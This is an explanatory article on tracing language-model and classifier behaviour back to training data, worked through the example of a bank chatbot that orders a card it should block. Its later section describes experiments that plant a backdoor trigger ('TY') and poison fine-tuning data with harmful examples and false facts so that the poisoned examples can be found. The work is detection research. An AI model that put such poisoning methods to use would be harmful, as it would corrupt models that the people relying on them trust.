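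However, the method takes about as long as ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161, and neither figure includes a compute-heavy preparatory calculation. Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts. One scores each training reply directly by its activations along **v**, which took 57 seconds. The other subtracts the score of the reply the model would have given anyway, which took 142 seconds and gave the best results for sycophancy on two of the four datasets. Both were less reliable when the subject of the training data was far from the trait. On the arithmetic data, the faster shortcut sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

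Besides the artificial datasets, the researchers used a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on just the 5% that the fastest shortcut ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. For very small selections like this, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions.

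For the bank, this method would work better for a complaint about agreeableness than for one about the lost-card label. The bank would need access to the model's activations, which commercial suppliers rarely give, and a direction that matches the complaint. Using a direction for flattery might not turn up the examples that taught the chatbot to skip a security step.

### Choosing the training stage and the unit

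The team can narrow down which training stage caused the behavior by sending the same message and system prompt to the model from before the bank's fine-tuning. If that model also orders the card, the cause is probably in data that only the developer holds. If it blocks the card, the cause is more likely to be in the bank's own conversations.

Fine-tuning can also change how closely a model follows its prompt. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) compared a model before and after training on brief replies, using a prompt that asked for concise, practical help. The paper acknowledges that the trained model may simply have followed this prompt more closely, and suggests varying the prompt while keeping the model fixed. The bank could test its model before and after fine-tuning, each time with and without a suspect instruction.

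The unit is what counts as one example. For an intent classifier, it is normally one labelled message. For a model fine-tuned on service conversations, it could be a whole conversation or a single reply by a clerk. A whole conversation is easier to remove cleanly, but its score may not show which reply mattered. The same problem arises in reward training, where the examples are the model's own replies. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) could not locate a learned behaviour from whole replies. It did find the behaviour's direction in the gradient of the crucial token in all three training runs, provided the target came from the context where the behaviour occurred.

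Long documents dilute the evidence in the same way. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* includes a task close to a chatbot's, in which a model learns invented rules for sending items to named queues. For one question, a standard method ranked a document that taught the relevant rule 1,499th out of 1,500, because the highest scores within it went to the names of items. The usual loss gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently:

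gradient of −log *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

For a word with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the one based on the odds. Switching to the odds moved the document up to 12th, and the words that gave the queue now had the highest scores.

When many examples teach the same thing, it is often better to trace them as a group. In a simpler task from the same study, one method found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had a single document, but under 10% when each had fifty. The bank could group its messages by wording, annotator or import date. Kowal and colleagues grouped theirs by features that a second model detected in the text, and removing whole groups also changed the trait. The team should choose its groups and target before seeing any scores, because if it tries enough groupings, one will look responsible by chance.

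## Tracing an intent decision in a small trained classifier

An intent classifier can be small enough to trace by hand. Suppose the bank's classifier has only two intents, "block card" and "replace card", and checks messages only for the words "lost" and "new". It was trained on five messages.

| Training message | "lost" | "new" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I lost my card | 1 | 0 | block |
| My card is lost | 1 | 0 | block |
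| I need a new card | 0 | 1 | replace |
| Please send a new card | 0 | 1 | replace |
| I lost my card and need a new one | 1 | 1 | replace (wrong) |

The label an annotator gave the last message is wrong, because the bank wants lost cards blocked first. Mistakes like this are common. For *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, Chen and Yu (2022) had five expert annotators check samples from ten dialogue datasets. Typically, about one conversation in ten contained a wrong label or some other fault. Labelling errors came more often from individual messages that were hard to interpret than from a general confusion between two labels. A message that both reports a lost card and asks for a new one is likely to be hard to interpret.

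The classifier uses logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to learn a choice between two labels. It has one weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score. It then turns the score into a probability:

probability of "replace card" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero gives "replace card" a probability of 0.5, and a positive score gives it a higher one. Training finds the weights that minimise the sum of the losses on the five messages plus half the sum of the squared weights. The second term, called regularisation, discourages large weights. The resulting weights are −0.42 for "lost" and +0.94 for "new".

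The customer's message, "I lost my card, can you send a new one?", contains both words. Its score is −0.42 + 0.94 = 0.52, which gives "replace card" a probability of 0.63, so the chatbot orders a card. With only two intents, the score measures how strongly the classifier favors one over the other, which makes it a convenient target for tracing.

With five messages, retraining is easy. Without the mislabelled message, the two "lost" messages and the two "new" messages mirror each other. The weights become −0.67 and +0.67, which cancel, so the customer's message gets a probability of exactly 0.50. The classifier's preference for "replace card" therefore depended entirely on the mislabelled message. For a real classifier, developers want to estimate the effect of removing a message without retraining.

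### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied a formula for this from statistics to modern machine learning. The formula uses gradients, and the gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. At the end of training, the gradients of the five losses and of the regularisation term add up to zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would still reduce the total loss. The formula follows in three steps.

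1. Give one message slightly more weight, by multiplying its loss by 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. The gradients no longer cancel. What remains is ε**g**, where **g** is the gradient of the loss on that message.
2. Work out how the parameters shift. They move until the gradients cancel again. If they move by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of the total loss changes by **H**Δθ, where **H** is a matrix called the Hessian. Setting **H**Δθ + ε**g** to zero gives Δθ = −ε**H**⁻¹**g**.
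3. Work out how the target shifts. If **t** is the gradient of the target, the target changes by **t** · Δθ, which is −ε **t** · **H**⁻¹**g**.

Removing a message takes its weight from 1 to 0, so ε is −1 and the minus signs cancel:

estimated change in the target on removing a message = **t** · **H**⁻¹**g**

The Hessian describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Where it curves steeply, removing one message shifts the parameters only a little, because moving them further would quickly raise the loss on the remaining messages. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The same push moves the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, **H**⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into how far they move.

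For the mislabelled message, the model gives the label "replace card" a probability of 0.63, which is 0.37 short of 1, so the gradient of the loss is −0.37 for each of the two words. The Hessian has 1.71 and 1.64 on its diagonal and 0.23 in both positions off the diagonal. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives a shift of −0.19 in the weight for "lost" and −0.20 in the weight for "new". The customer's message contains both words, so its score should fall by 0.39, from 0.52 to 0.13. This gives a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.50 after retraining.

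The table compares the estimated shifts in the score with those from retraining. Positive numbers mean removing the message moves the decision towards "block card".

| Message removed | Estimated shift towards "block card" | Shift after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled message | +0.39 | +0.52 |
| Either of the other "replace card" messages | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Either "block card" message | −0.20 | −0.24 |

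The estimates rank the messages correctly and all have the right sign, but they are all too small. They also show which messages the team should keep, since removing a "block card" message would make the mistake worse.

Removing the mislabelled message only leaves the classifier undecided. Koh and Liang extend the formula to changed labels by subtracting the gradient for the message with its old label and adding the gradient with its new one. For the bank, this predicts that relabelling the message as "block card" would reduce the probability of "replace card" to 0.37, and retraining with the new label also gives 0.37.

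With only two weights, the team could have guessed the problem by looking at them, but that gets harder as a model grows. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They removed all but four of the children from the data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then made mistakes about many other children. Its weight for being a child didn't stand out, as 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But when the researchers traced one of the mistakes, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

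### When the estimate goes wrong

The influence function underestimates because it uses the Hessian of the full training set, which still includes the curvature that the removed message contributed. In effect, the message continues to resist its own removal. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing the estimate by 1 − *h*, where *h* measures how much of the resistance comes from the message itself. In logistic regression:

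*h* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (**x** · **H**⁻¹**x**)

Here **x** is the message's list of features and *p* is the probability the model gives to either label. For the mislabelled message, *h* is about 0.245, and the estimated shift rises from 0.39 to 0.52. The predicted probability becomes 0.50, which matches the result of retraining to two decimal places.

The correction matters most when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. This is common when each word has its own weight. One dataset the researchers used, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, had 3,294 word features and 4,137 emails. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples from this and four other datasets of images, sounds and text, then retrained. The ordinary influence function usually underestimated the effect of the removal, while the corrected version's predictions stayed close to it.

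In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) later worked out how the error scales for logistic regression on artificial data with many more examples than features. With *d* features and *n* examples, the ordinary estimate for one removed example has an error of roughly *d*^1.5/*n*². Recomputing the Hessian without that example, which is equivalent to the correction when only one example is removed, reduces the error to roughly *d*/*n*². Both errors fall to about a quarter when *n* doubles.

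The formula also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Logistic regression with regularisation has a single minimum, but neural networks generally don't, and developers often stop training them early. Koh and Liang added a constant to the Hessian (damping) to make it invertible, and tested the formula on a small image network that had not finished training. The predicted and actual effects of removing examples still had a correlation of 0.86.

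Three years later, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) ran the first substantial test on modern text classifiers in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence followed from another. For each test example, they removed the tenth of the training data with the highest influence scores, retrained the model, and measured how its confidence in its original answer changed. They repeated this for other tenths of the data and averaged the results over five random starts.

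| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, reviews | Change in confidence, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Those that most supported the answer | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Those that most opposed it | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Those with least influence | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| A random tenth | −1.67% | +0.13% |

The examples the formula ranked as most supportive clearly mattered. The evidence that the opposing examples mattered is weaker, especially on reviews, where removing them barely changed the model's confidence. Removing 1,000 examples at once also provides little evidence about whether the formula can pick out a single message, which the bank's team wants it to do.

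The influential examples suggested that the model had a bad habit of counting shared words. The model correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". But the training pairs that most supported this answer had little to do with active and passive sentences. The two sentences in each pair did share words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov caution that a pattern among influential examples is a reason to suspect such a habit but does not prove it.

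Calculating the full Hessian is impractical for a large network, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided storing it by approximating the product **H**⁻¹**t** directly, which they could reuse for every training example. Even with this shortcut and two-thirds of BERT's layers frozen, scoring the 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics processor. Developers need further approximations for large language models.

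### Following the training run

The influence function compares two finished models. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead adds up what an example did during training. Training proceeds in small steps. At each one, the procedure takes some examples and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces their loss. A step on one message changes the parameters by −η**g**, where η is the step size, so it changes the target by about −η(**t** · **g**). TracIn adds these changes together:

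contribution of a message = −Σ η(**t** · **g**), over all the steps that used the message

Each term is the product from the influence function with the inverse Hessian left out. In the ideal case, where each step uses one example and the calculation includes every change exactly, the contributions of all training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss during training.

Replaying every step would be impractical, so TracIn normally uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals. It calculates the product for every training example at each checkpoint, as if training had used each example once since the previous checkpoint. This example uses a step size of 1 and two checkpoints of the bank's classifier, one before training, with both weights at zero, and one at the end. The mislabelled message contributes 1.00 + 0.75 = 1.75 towards "replace card".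 Each of the other "replace card" messages contributes 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78, and each "block card" message contributes −0.50 − 0.40 = −0.90. The step size was arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of these totals are meaningful, but their order is the same as before.

TracIn is easy to program and doesn't require the model to have reached its lowest loss. It also handles duplicates better, since it credits every copy of a message for its part in training, even when removing one copy would change little. However, TracIn doesn't estimate what removing a message would do. A message with a high contribution pushed the model towards the mistake, but the model might have made the same mistake without it.

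The results also depend on which checkpoints the developer kept. Garima and colleagues found that different checkpoints of an image classifier highlighted different classes, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. They warn that using the final checkpoint alone can give noisy results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume one example per step, as the ideal version does, because training that way would be far too slow. A bank that buys a finished classifier may have no checkpoints.

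Garima and colleagues also tried TracIn on a text classifier that sorted 560,000 Wikipedia summaries into 14 categories. They looked for training examples that worked against the correct label "office-holder" for Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president. After they filtered out misclassified examples, the top three were all labelled "artist" and had political connections. One was about a pop singer who was also a politician. A correct label can mislead a model if it covers only half of what a text is about, and the same could happen with a bank message that contains two requests.

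### Splitting the score among the examples

Representer points divide the score itself among the training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the gradients cancel at the end of training. In the bank's classifier, the gradient of the regularisation term is simply the list of weights, so the weights must equal the sum of the five messages' gradients with the sign reversed. The score for the customer's message then splits exactly:

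0.517 = 0.747 + 0.282 + 0.282 − 0.397 − 0.397

The first number is for the mislabelled message, the next two are for the other "replace card" messages, and the last two are for the "block card" messages. Each contribution is the model's error on the training message multiplied by that message's similarity to the customer's message.

Removing the mislabelled message lowers the score by 0.517 and leaves the classifier undecided. The message's share of the score is larger, at 0.747, and a drop of that size would have made "block card" the more likely intent. The two numbers differ because training on only the other four messages gives different weights.

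In a neural network, the method applies this split to the final layer and treats the earlier layers as a fixed way of turning a message into features. Yeh and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to prepare an image classifier and then 0.1 seconds to explain each image, compared with 267 seconds per image for the influence function. But as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, the method misses a training example's effect on the earlier layers. The final layer also needs regularisation and very precise training. If the developer didn't train it that way, someone has to adjust it first, and Garima and colleagues object that the explanation may then be unfaithful to the original model.

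Negative contributions can be as informative as positive ones. Yeh and colleagues' classifier mistook 12 of 181 test images of antelopes for deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most strongly against "antelope". Each of the four showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labeled only as the other animal.

### Looking for similar messages

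The method that takes the least compute is finding nearest neighbours, the training messages most similar to the customer's, and it needs no gradients or checkpoints. The table shows the results of all four methods for the customer's message. In the first three columns of numbers, a positive value means that the training message supported "replace card".

| Training message | Influence function | TracIn | Representer points | Distance |
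|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled message | 0.39 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each other "replace card" message | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Each "block card" message | −0.20 | −0.90 | −0.40 | 1 |

Measuring distance finds the mislabelled message immediately, since it contains the same two words as the customer's. But it can't separate the other four messages or show which way they pushed the decision. Their labels would show this here, but labels don't always do so. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the 7s in the training data made it less confident about a particular 7, because the model treated them as very different from it.

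A short distance doesn't guarantee much influence either, because the classifier might have fitted the message almost as well without it. Even so, nearest neighbours are a sensible first search for a small classifier. If the closest message has an obviously wrong label, the team can correct it and retrain, and may not need the other methods.

### Why the same odd messages keep appearing

A team that traces many decisions with influence functions is likely to see the same few strange messages repeatedly. In logistic regression, the size of a message's gradient depends on how far the model's prediction is from the message's label, so mislabelled and unusual messages tend to have large gradients. Removing such a message shifts the parameters a lot, which affects decisions about all kinds of other messages.

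This happens even with the bank's five messages. Suppose another customer writes "I need a new card", and the classifier correctly chooses "replace card". An ordinary training message with the same words supports this decision with an influence of 0.18. The mislabelled message ranks first, with 0.20, although it is an odd explanation for a correct answer.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, propose dividing an example's influence by how far its removal would move the parameters:

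relative influence = influence / length of **H**⁻¹**g**

This favours messages that affect the traced decision without changing much else. For "I need a new card", the ordinary message now scores 0.99 and the mislabelled one 0.73, so the order reverses. For the original lost-card decision, the mislabelled message still comes first, at 1.41 against about 0.85 for each of the others, because it pushes the weights in exactly the direction that affects that decision. A second version of the method divides by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss, which limits how much the model's predictions may change overall.

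The researchers compared the methods on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Under the ordinary influence function, only 2,704 different training images ranked as most influential, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. Under relative influence, 8,582 different images ranked first, with an average probability of 0.93. The researchers then retrained the model without the top-ranked image for each of 100 test digits. Removing the influence function's top image raised the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. Removing the top image under relative influence changed the parameters only a tenth as much as removing the one under the influence function.

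A text example shows the difference more clearly. A neural network trained to identify the language a surname came from correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The influence function returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Haryukov" and other names ending in "kov".

Relative influence is not a more accurate version of influence. In the bank's example, retraining confirms that removing the mislabelled message affects "I need a new card" more than removing the ordinary one does. Barshan and colleagues suggest that people receiving an explanation may prefer typical examples, while someone looking for faults in the data may want to see both lists. The bank's team is looking for faults, so it should examine the outliers too.

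### Using influence to find wrong labels

Koh and Liang used the outliers to check labels. They took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, reversed a random 10% of the labels, and trained a logistic regression model. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, which estimates how much removing an email from the training data would change the model's loss on that email. A simulated reviewer went down the list and corrected any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, the reviewer found the wrong labels sooner with this ranking than by checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking them at random.

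In the bank's messages, self-influence can lead a reviewer to the labelling mistake sooner than loss. The mislabelled message has a self-influence of 0.15, compared with 0.09 for each "block card" message and 0.05 for each other "replace card" message, so the reviewer would check it first. Its loss is only 0.47, because the model has learned to fit it, while the two correct "block card" messages each have a loss of 0.51. A reviewer who started with the highest loss would check both of them before finding the mistake.

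Garima and colleagues ran a similar test on images. They replaced 10% of the labels with the wrong label that a trained model scored highest, which is closer to the mistakes people make. Checking the top fifth of TracIn's ranking uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the network's final layer, which for influence functions was a compromise to keep the computation manageable.

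Both experiments assume that the reviewer always recognises a wrong label. The bank's staff might, but an outside annotator could easily approve "replace card" again.

### Classifiers that answer from stored examples

A developer can also avoid having to estimate influence by choosing a classifier that compares new messages directly with its examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the labelled messages and gives a new message the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the closest few. The developer then knows exactly which messages decided the answer. If the bank's chatbot copied the label of the closest message, the mislabelled message alone would have produced "replace card". Correcting its label would fix the decision without retraining.

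*Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a classifier of this sort on BANKING77, a public collection of customer messages with 77 banking intents. The classifier compares a message with five stored ones, each from a different intent, and decides by distance. The paper's tool, SemLa, places the message beside the closest example with the same label and a contrasting example with another label, and shows which words link them. For the lost-card message, the team could see the comparison it needs, a "replace card" example next to a "block card" one.

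Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov note that classifiers with built-in links to their training examples need a special design and may be less accurate. The links also explain only part of a decision. A neural network usually has to convert each message into a list of numbers before the classifier can measure distance, and that network learned from data too. The link shows which stored message decided the answer, but not why the network gave the two messages similar numbers.

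Sometimes a classifier chooses the wrong intent because of a single word. Battogtokh and colleagues used SemLa to study an ordinary fine-tuned classifier that confused requests for a spare card with questions about topping up an account by card. They found that it linked the word "card" too strongly with topping up. They trained it further on top-up messages that didn't contain "card" and on messages that did contain it from the intents the classifier had confused with topping up. This removed those confusions and raised accuracy from 88.67% to 88.90%, or seven more correct answers among 3,080 test messages. Extra training on messages chosen without regard to that word added three correct answers. The researchers had found the problem by studying mistakes on the same test messages, so the benefit for new customers could be smaller.

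## Tracing a language model's reply to its training data with gradients

Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with an open language model of 7 billion parameters, and a developer fine-tunes it on 5,000 of the bank's own service conversations. A customer reports a lost card, and the chatbot replies, "Of course! I've ordered a new card." The bank owns the conversations, so it can search and change them. The influence function is still the product of the target's gradient, the inverse Hessian, and the gradient of a training example, but all three are enormous for a model this large.

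### Why the exact formula is out of reach

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store. Koh and Liang's shortcut avoids storing the Hessian but takes too long for a model this large. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the shortcut often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

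The size of the training gradients is also a problem, because each contains one number for every parameter that training adjusts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one gradient for a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model takes 25.1 gigabytes, so the bank's 5,000 conversations would need about 125 terabytes. Many developers instead fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. This reduces each gradient to 8 megabytes and the whole set to 40 gigabytes. Pretraining data are far harder to search. Computing a gradient for every pretraining text would cost about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat the computation for every reply.

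Language models also violate the formula's assumption of a single lowest point, so Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with a close relative, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add damping. The formula then estimates a slightly different quantity, which is how the parameters would move if one example counted for more while a penalty kept the parameters and the model's outputs close to their present values. This is closer to making a small correction to the finished model than to retraining it without the example.

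### Compressing the gradients

The TRAK method (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates a large network with something like the bank's small classifier. It has five steps.

1. Approximate the model with a straight line around its trained parameters. The model then behaves like a logistic regression in which the features of each example are the entries of its gradient.
2. Multiply each gradient by a matrix of random numbers. This shrinks a list of millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand, while the dot products between gradients stay almost the same.
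3. Apply an influence formula to the short lists.
4. Repeat this with several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

The formula in the third step is:

score of example *j* = (1 − *p*ⱼ) × (**r** · **K**⁻¹**g**ⱼ)

Here **r** is the compressed gradient for the reply, **g**ⱼ is the one for the training example, and *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to that example's correct output. **K** is a matrix that describes how the entries of the compressed training gradients vary together, and it replaces the Hessian. If each compressed gradient has 4,000 numbers, **K** has 16 million entries, and a computer can invert it easily. The compressed gradients of all 5,000 conversations would take about 80 megabytes per model. To trace another reply, the developer computes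 one new gradient per model and compares it with the stored ones.

Averaging over several models reduces the effect of chance in training. It also helps with duplicates, since some of the models will have trained on only one of the copies. This requires training several models, but Park and colleagues found that checkpoints from a few runs can replace many separate runs. On an image classifier, 100 checkpoints from five runs predicted the effects of changing the training data with a rank correlation of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separately trained models. Overall, TRAK performed nearly as well as a method that trains thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

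TRAK did much worse when it had more text to search. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it to find sentences that stated facts an 8-billion-parameter model had been asked about. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a perfect method would average 1. TRAK averaged 0.401 when it chose among about 300 sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million.

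### Making the scores comparable

The problem arose partly because some texts have large gradients whatever the question. A long or repetitive passage can rank highly for many unrelated replies, as the odd messages did in the small classifier. Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, corrects for this in several places.

1. Compute the gradient for the reply, leaving out the customer's message, and a gradient for each whole training text.
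2. Divide each entry by its typical size. The optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, usually keeps a record of these sizes.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Reduce the parts that many gradients have in common. TrackStar estimates these from the training texts and from other questions of the same kind, so that a shared question format counts for less.
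5. Scale each list to length one. The score is then the dot product of the two lists, which depends only on how closely their directions agree.

Scaling made the biggest difference. On the 19.6 million sentences, comparing compressed gradients without corrections scored 0.064, scaling alone raised this to 0.266, and the full method reached 0.365. As with relative influence, the drawback is that the score no longer reflects how strongly a training text affects the model overall.

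The researchers then searched the entire pretraining set of the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For 51.5% of the facts, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that stated the fact. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, but for each new question the researchers only had to compute its gradient and compare it with the stored ones. The same kind of index for the bank's conversations would take up about 1.3 gigabytes.

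The researchers also traced the model's wrong answers on 1,592 facts, with less conclusive results. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, but many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the answer key said Australia, but both countries have one. More often, the passages only partly matched the question or the answer, such as by sharing a name. Similarly, the top conversation the bank's team finds probably won't show a clerk making exactly the chatbot's mistake.

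### Factoring the curvature

EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues adapted to language models, compresses the curvature matrix but not the training gradients. It uses the fact that, for each token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs.

1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring how its parameters interact with those of other layers.
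2. Assume that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. Two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, can then replace the layer's share of the large one.
3. Find the main directions of variation in each small matrix, and measure how much real gradients vary along each combination of them. This corrects some of the error from the second step.
4. To apply the inverse to a reply's gradient, express it in those directions, divide each part by the measured variation plus the damping, and convert it back.

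A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its share of the full matrix has about 4 million billion entries. EK-FAC instead stores 336 million numbers for that layer, roughly five times the number of weights. The developer calculates these numbers once per model. For each reply, the developer then computes one gradient, puts it through the fourth step once, and takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of every training example under consideration.

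Those training gradients are too large to keep, so the developer has to compute them again for each search. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The first searched only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this can miss related texts that use different words. The second compressed the gradients of many queries, held hundreds of them in memory, and computed each training gradient once for all of them. The bank doesn't need the word filter for 5,000 conversations, but handling queries together would let its developer trace a month of complaints in a single pass.

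EK-FAC can also divide a score among layers and tokens, which would help a team find the relevant part of a long conversation. Text highlighted by token score takes some practice to read. If a text is influential because the model learned to predict "George" after "President", the highlight falls on "President". Grosse and colleagues also caution that the sign (positive or negative) of a single token's contribution is hard to interpret.

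The calculations left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They also covered only pretrained models, even when the reply being traced came from a fine-tuned assistant. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language account of the work, names fine-tuning as the next step because each fine-tuning objective could have surprising consequences.

### Comparing internal states

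Li and colleagues introduced RepT in October 2025 and designed it for fine-tuning data. It uses one layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces for each token, instead of parameter gradients.

The developer first picks a layer by measuring, on a small set of examples, how similar each layer's numbers are to those of the layer before. They choose the layer where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear lowest point. For the reply and every training example, they then join two lists of numbers. The first is the layer's state at the last token of the request, which summarises the text so far. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at the first token of the reply, which shows how that state would have to change to make the reply more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the joined lists, which measures how closely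 they point the same way. Computing the score doesn't require a Hessian, but the score doesn't directly estimate what would happen if the bank removed a conversation from the training data.

To test RepT, the researchers mixed 4,750 ordinary instruction examples with 250 harmful ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture with LoRA. Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 0.53% of 1,000 new harmful requests after training on clean data only, and to 100% after training on the mixture. For each of these requests, the researchers ranked the training examples and counted how many at the top were harmful. A random ranking would average 5% harmful examples there. The table includes LESS, which compares compressed gradients by direction and was the strongest older method in this test.

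| Model | RepT, top 10 | RepT, top 250 | LESS, top 10 | LESS, top 250 | Influence function, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.6% | 98.8% | 90.4% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 96.6% | 97.8% | 29.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 24.3% | 23.1% |

Li and colleagues blame the older methods' results largely on reply length. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, so examples with short replies tend to have larger gradients and can outrank more relevant examples.

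In another test, they planted a backdoor in 5,000 ordinary examples by adding the trigger "TY" to the start of 5% of the requests and changing the sentiment of the responses to those requests. At least 99.7% of RepT's top 250 results were planted examples, while no other method exceeded 8%. They also mixed 900 clean examples with 100 containing a false fact, made by replacing silver's symbol with sodium's or Canada with Korea. Between 88% and 98% of RepT's top 100 results contained the false fact. The ordinary influence function did much better than before on its top ten results, up to 97.5% of which were correct.

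RepT was also fast. On the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, it took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the influence function, and stored 14 kilobytes per example. With full fine-tuning it took 26 minutes, while LESS took 140 hours. On a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA, it took about five hours, and 98.5% of the 100 training examples it ranked highest were harmful.

These results are impressive, but the test was easy. The harmful examples formed a distinct group, made up 5% of the data, and changed the model's behaviour almost completely. Any of the 250 counted as a correct answer for any harmful request, so RepT did not have to identify which ones had caused a particular response. A method that only detected harmful requests could have scored just as well, because the ordinary examples were mostly about other subjects. The backdoor test is stronger evidence because the planted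 requests otherwise resembled the clean ones, but they still shared an artificial marker.

The bank's problem has no such marker. The conversations that taught the chatbot to skip blocking the card may be polite and accurate, and may sit among others in which a clerk handled a lost card properly. RepT's focus on the start of the reply could also be a weakness. At the last layer, the gradient at that point reflects only the next token, and "Of course!" could also begin a reply that blocks the card.

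### Nudging the model towards the reply

Researchers at ETH Zurich describe DABGO in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (June 2026). The method reverses the usual approach by examining how learning the reply would change the model's loss on the training examples.

The developer makes two copies of the model. Ten small training steps make the reply more likely in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less likely in the other. Both sets of steps go easy on the parameters that matter most to the training data as a whole. The developer then measures the loss on every training example in both copies:

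score of an example = | loss in the copy nudged away − loss in the copy nudged towards |

If nudging the model towards "I've ordered a new card" also makes a particular service conversation much easier to predict, the two are closely connected in the model. The method assumes that this connection works both ways, and that training on the conversation also made the reply more likely. The influence function gives this assumption some support, because when the target is a loss, the formula gives the same number if the reply and the training example are swapped.

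DABGO needs no gradients for individual training examples and no large index, but it has to run every example through both copies for each new reply. That is manageable for 5,000 conversations and a few complaints, but would take a great deal of compute for a pretraining set. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so a developer would have to look at the two losses to tell whether an example supported the reply or worked against it.

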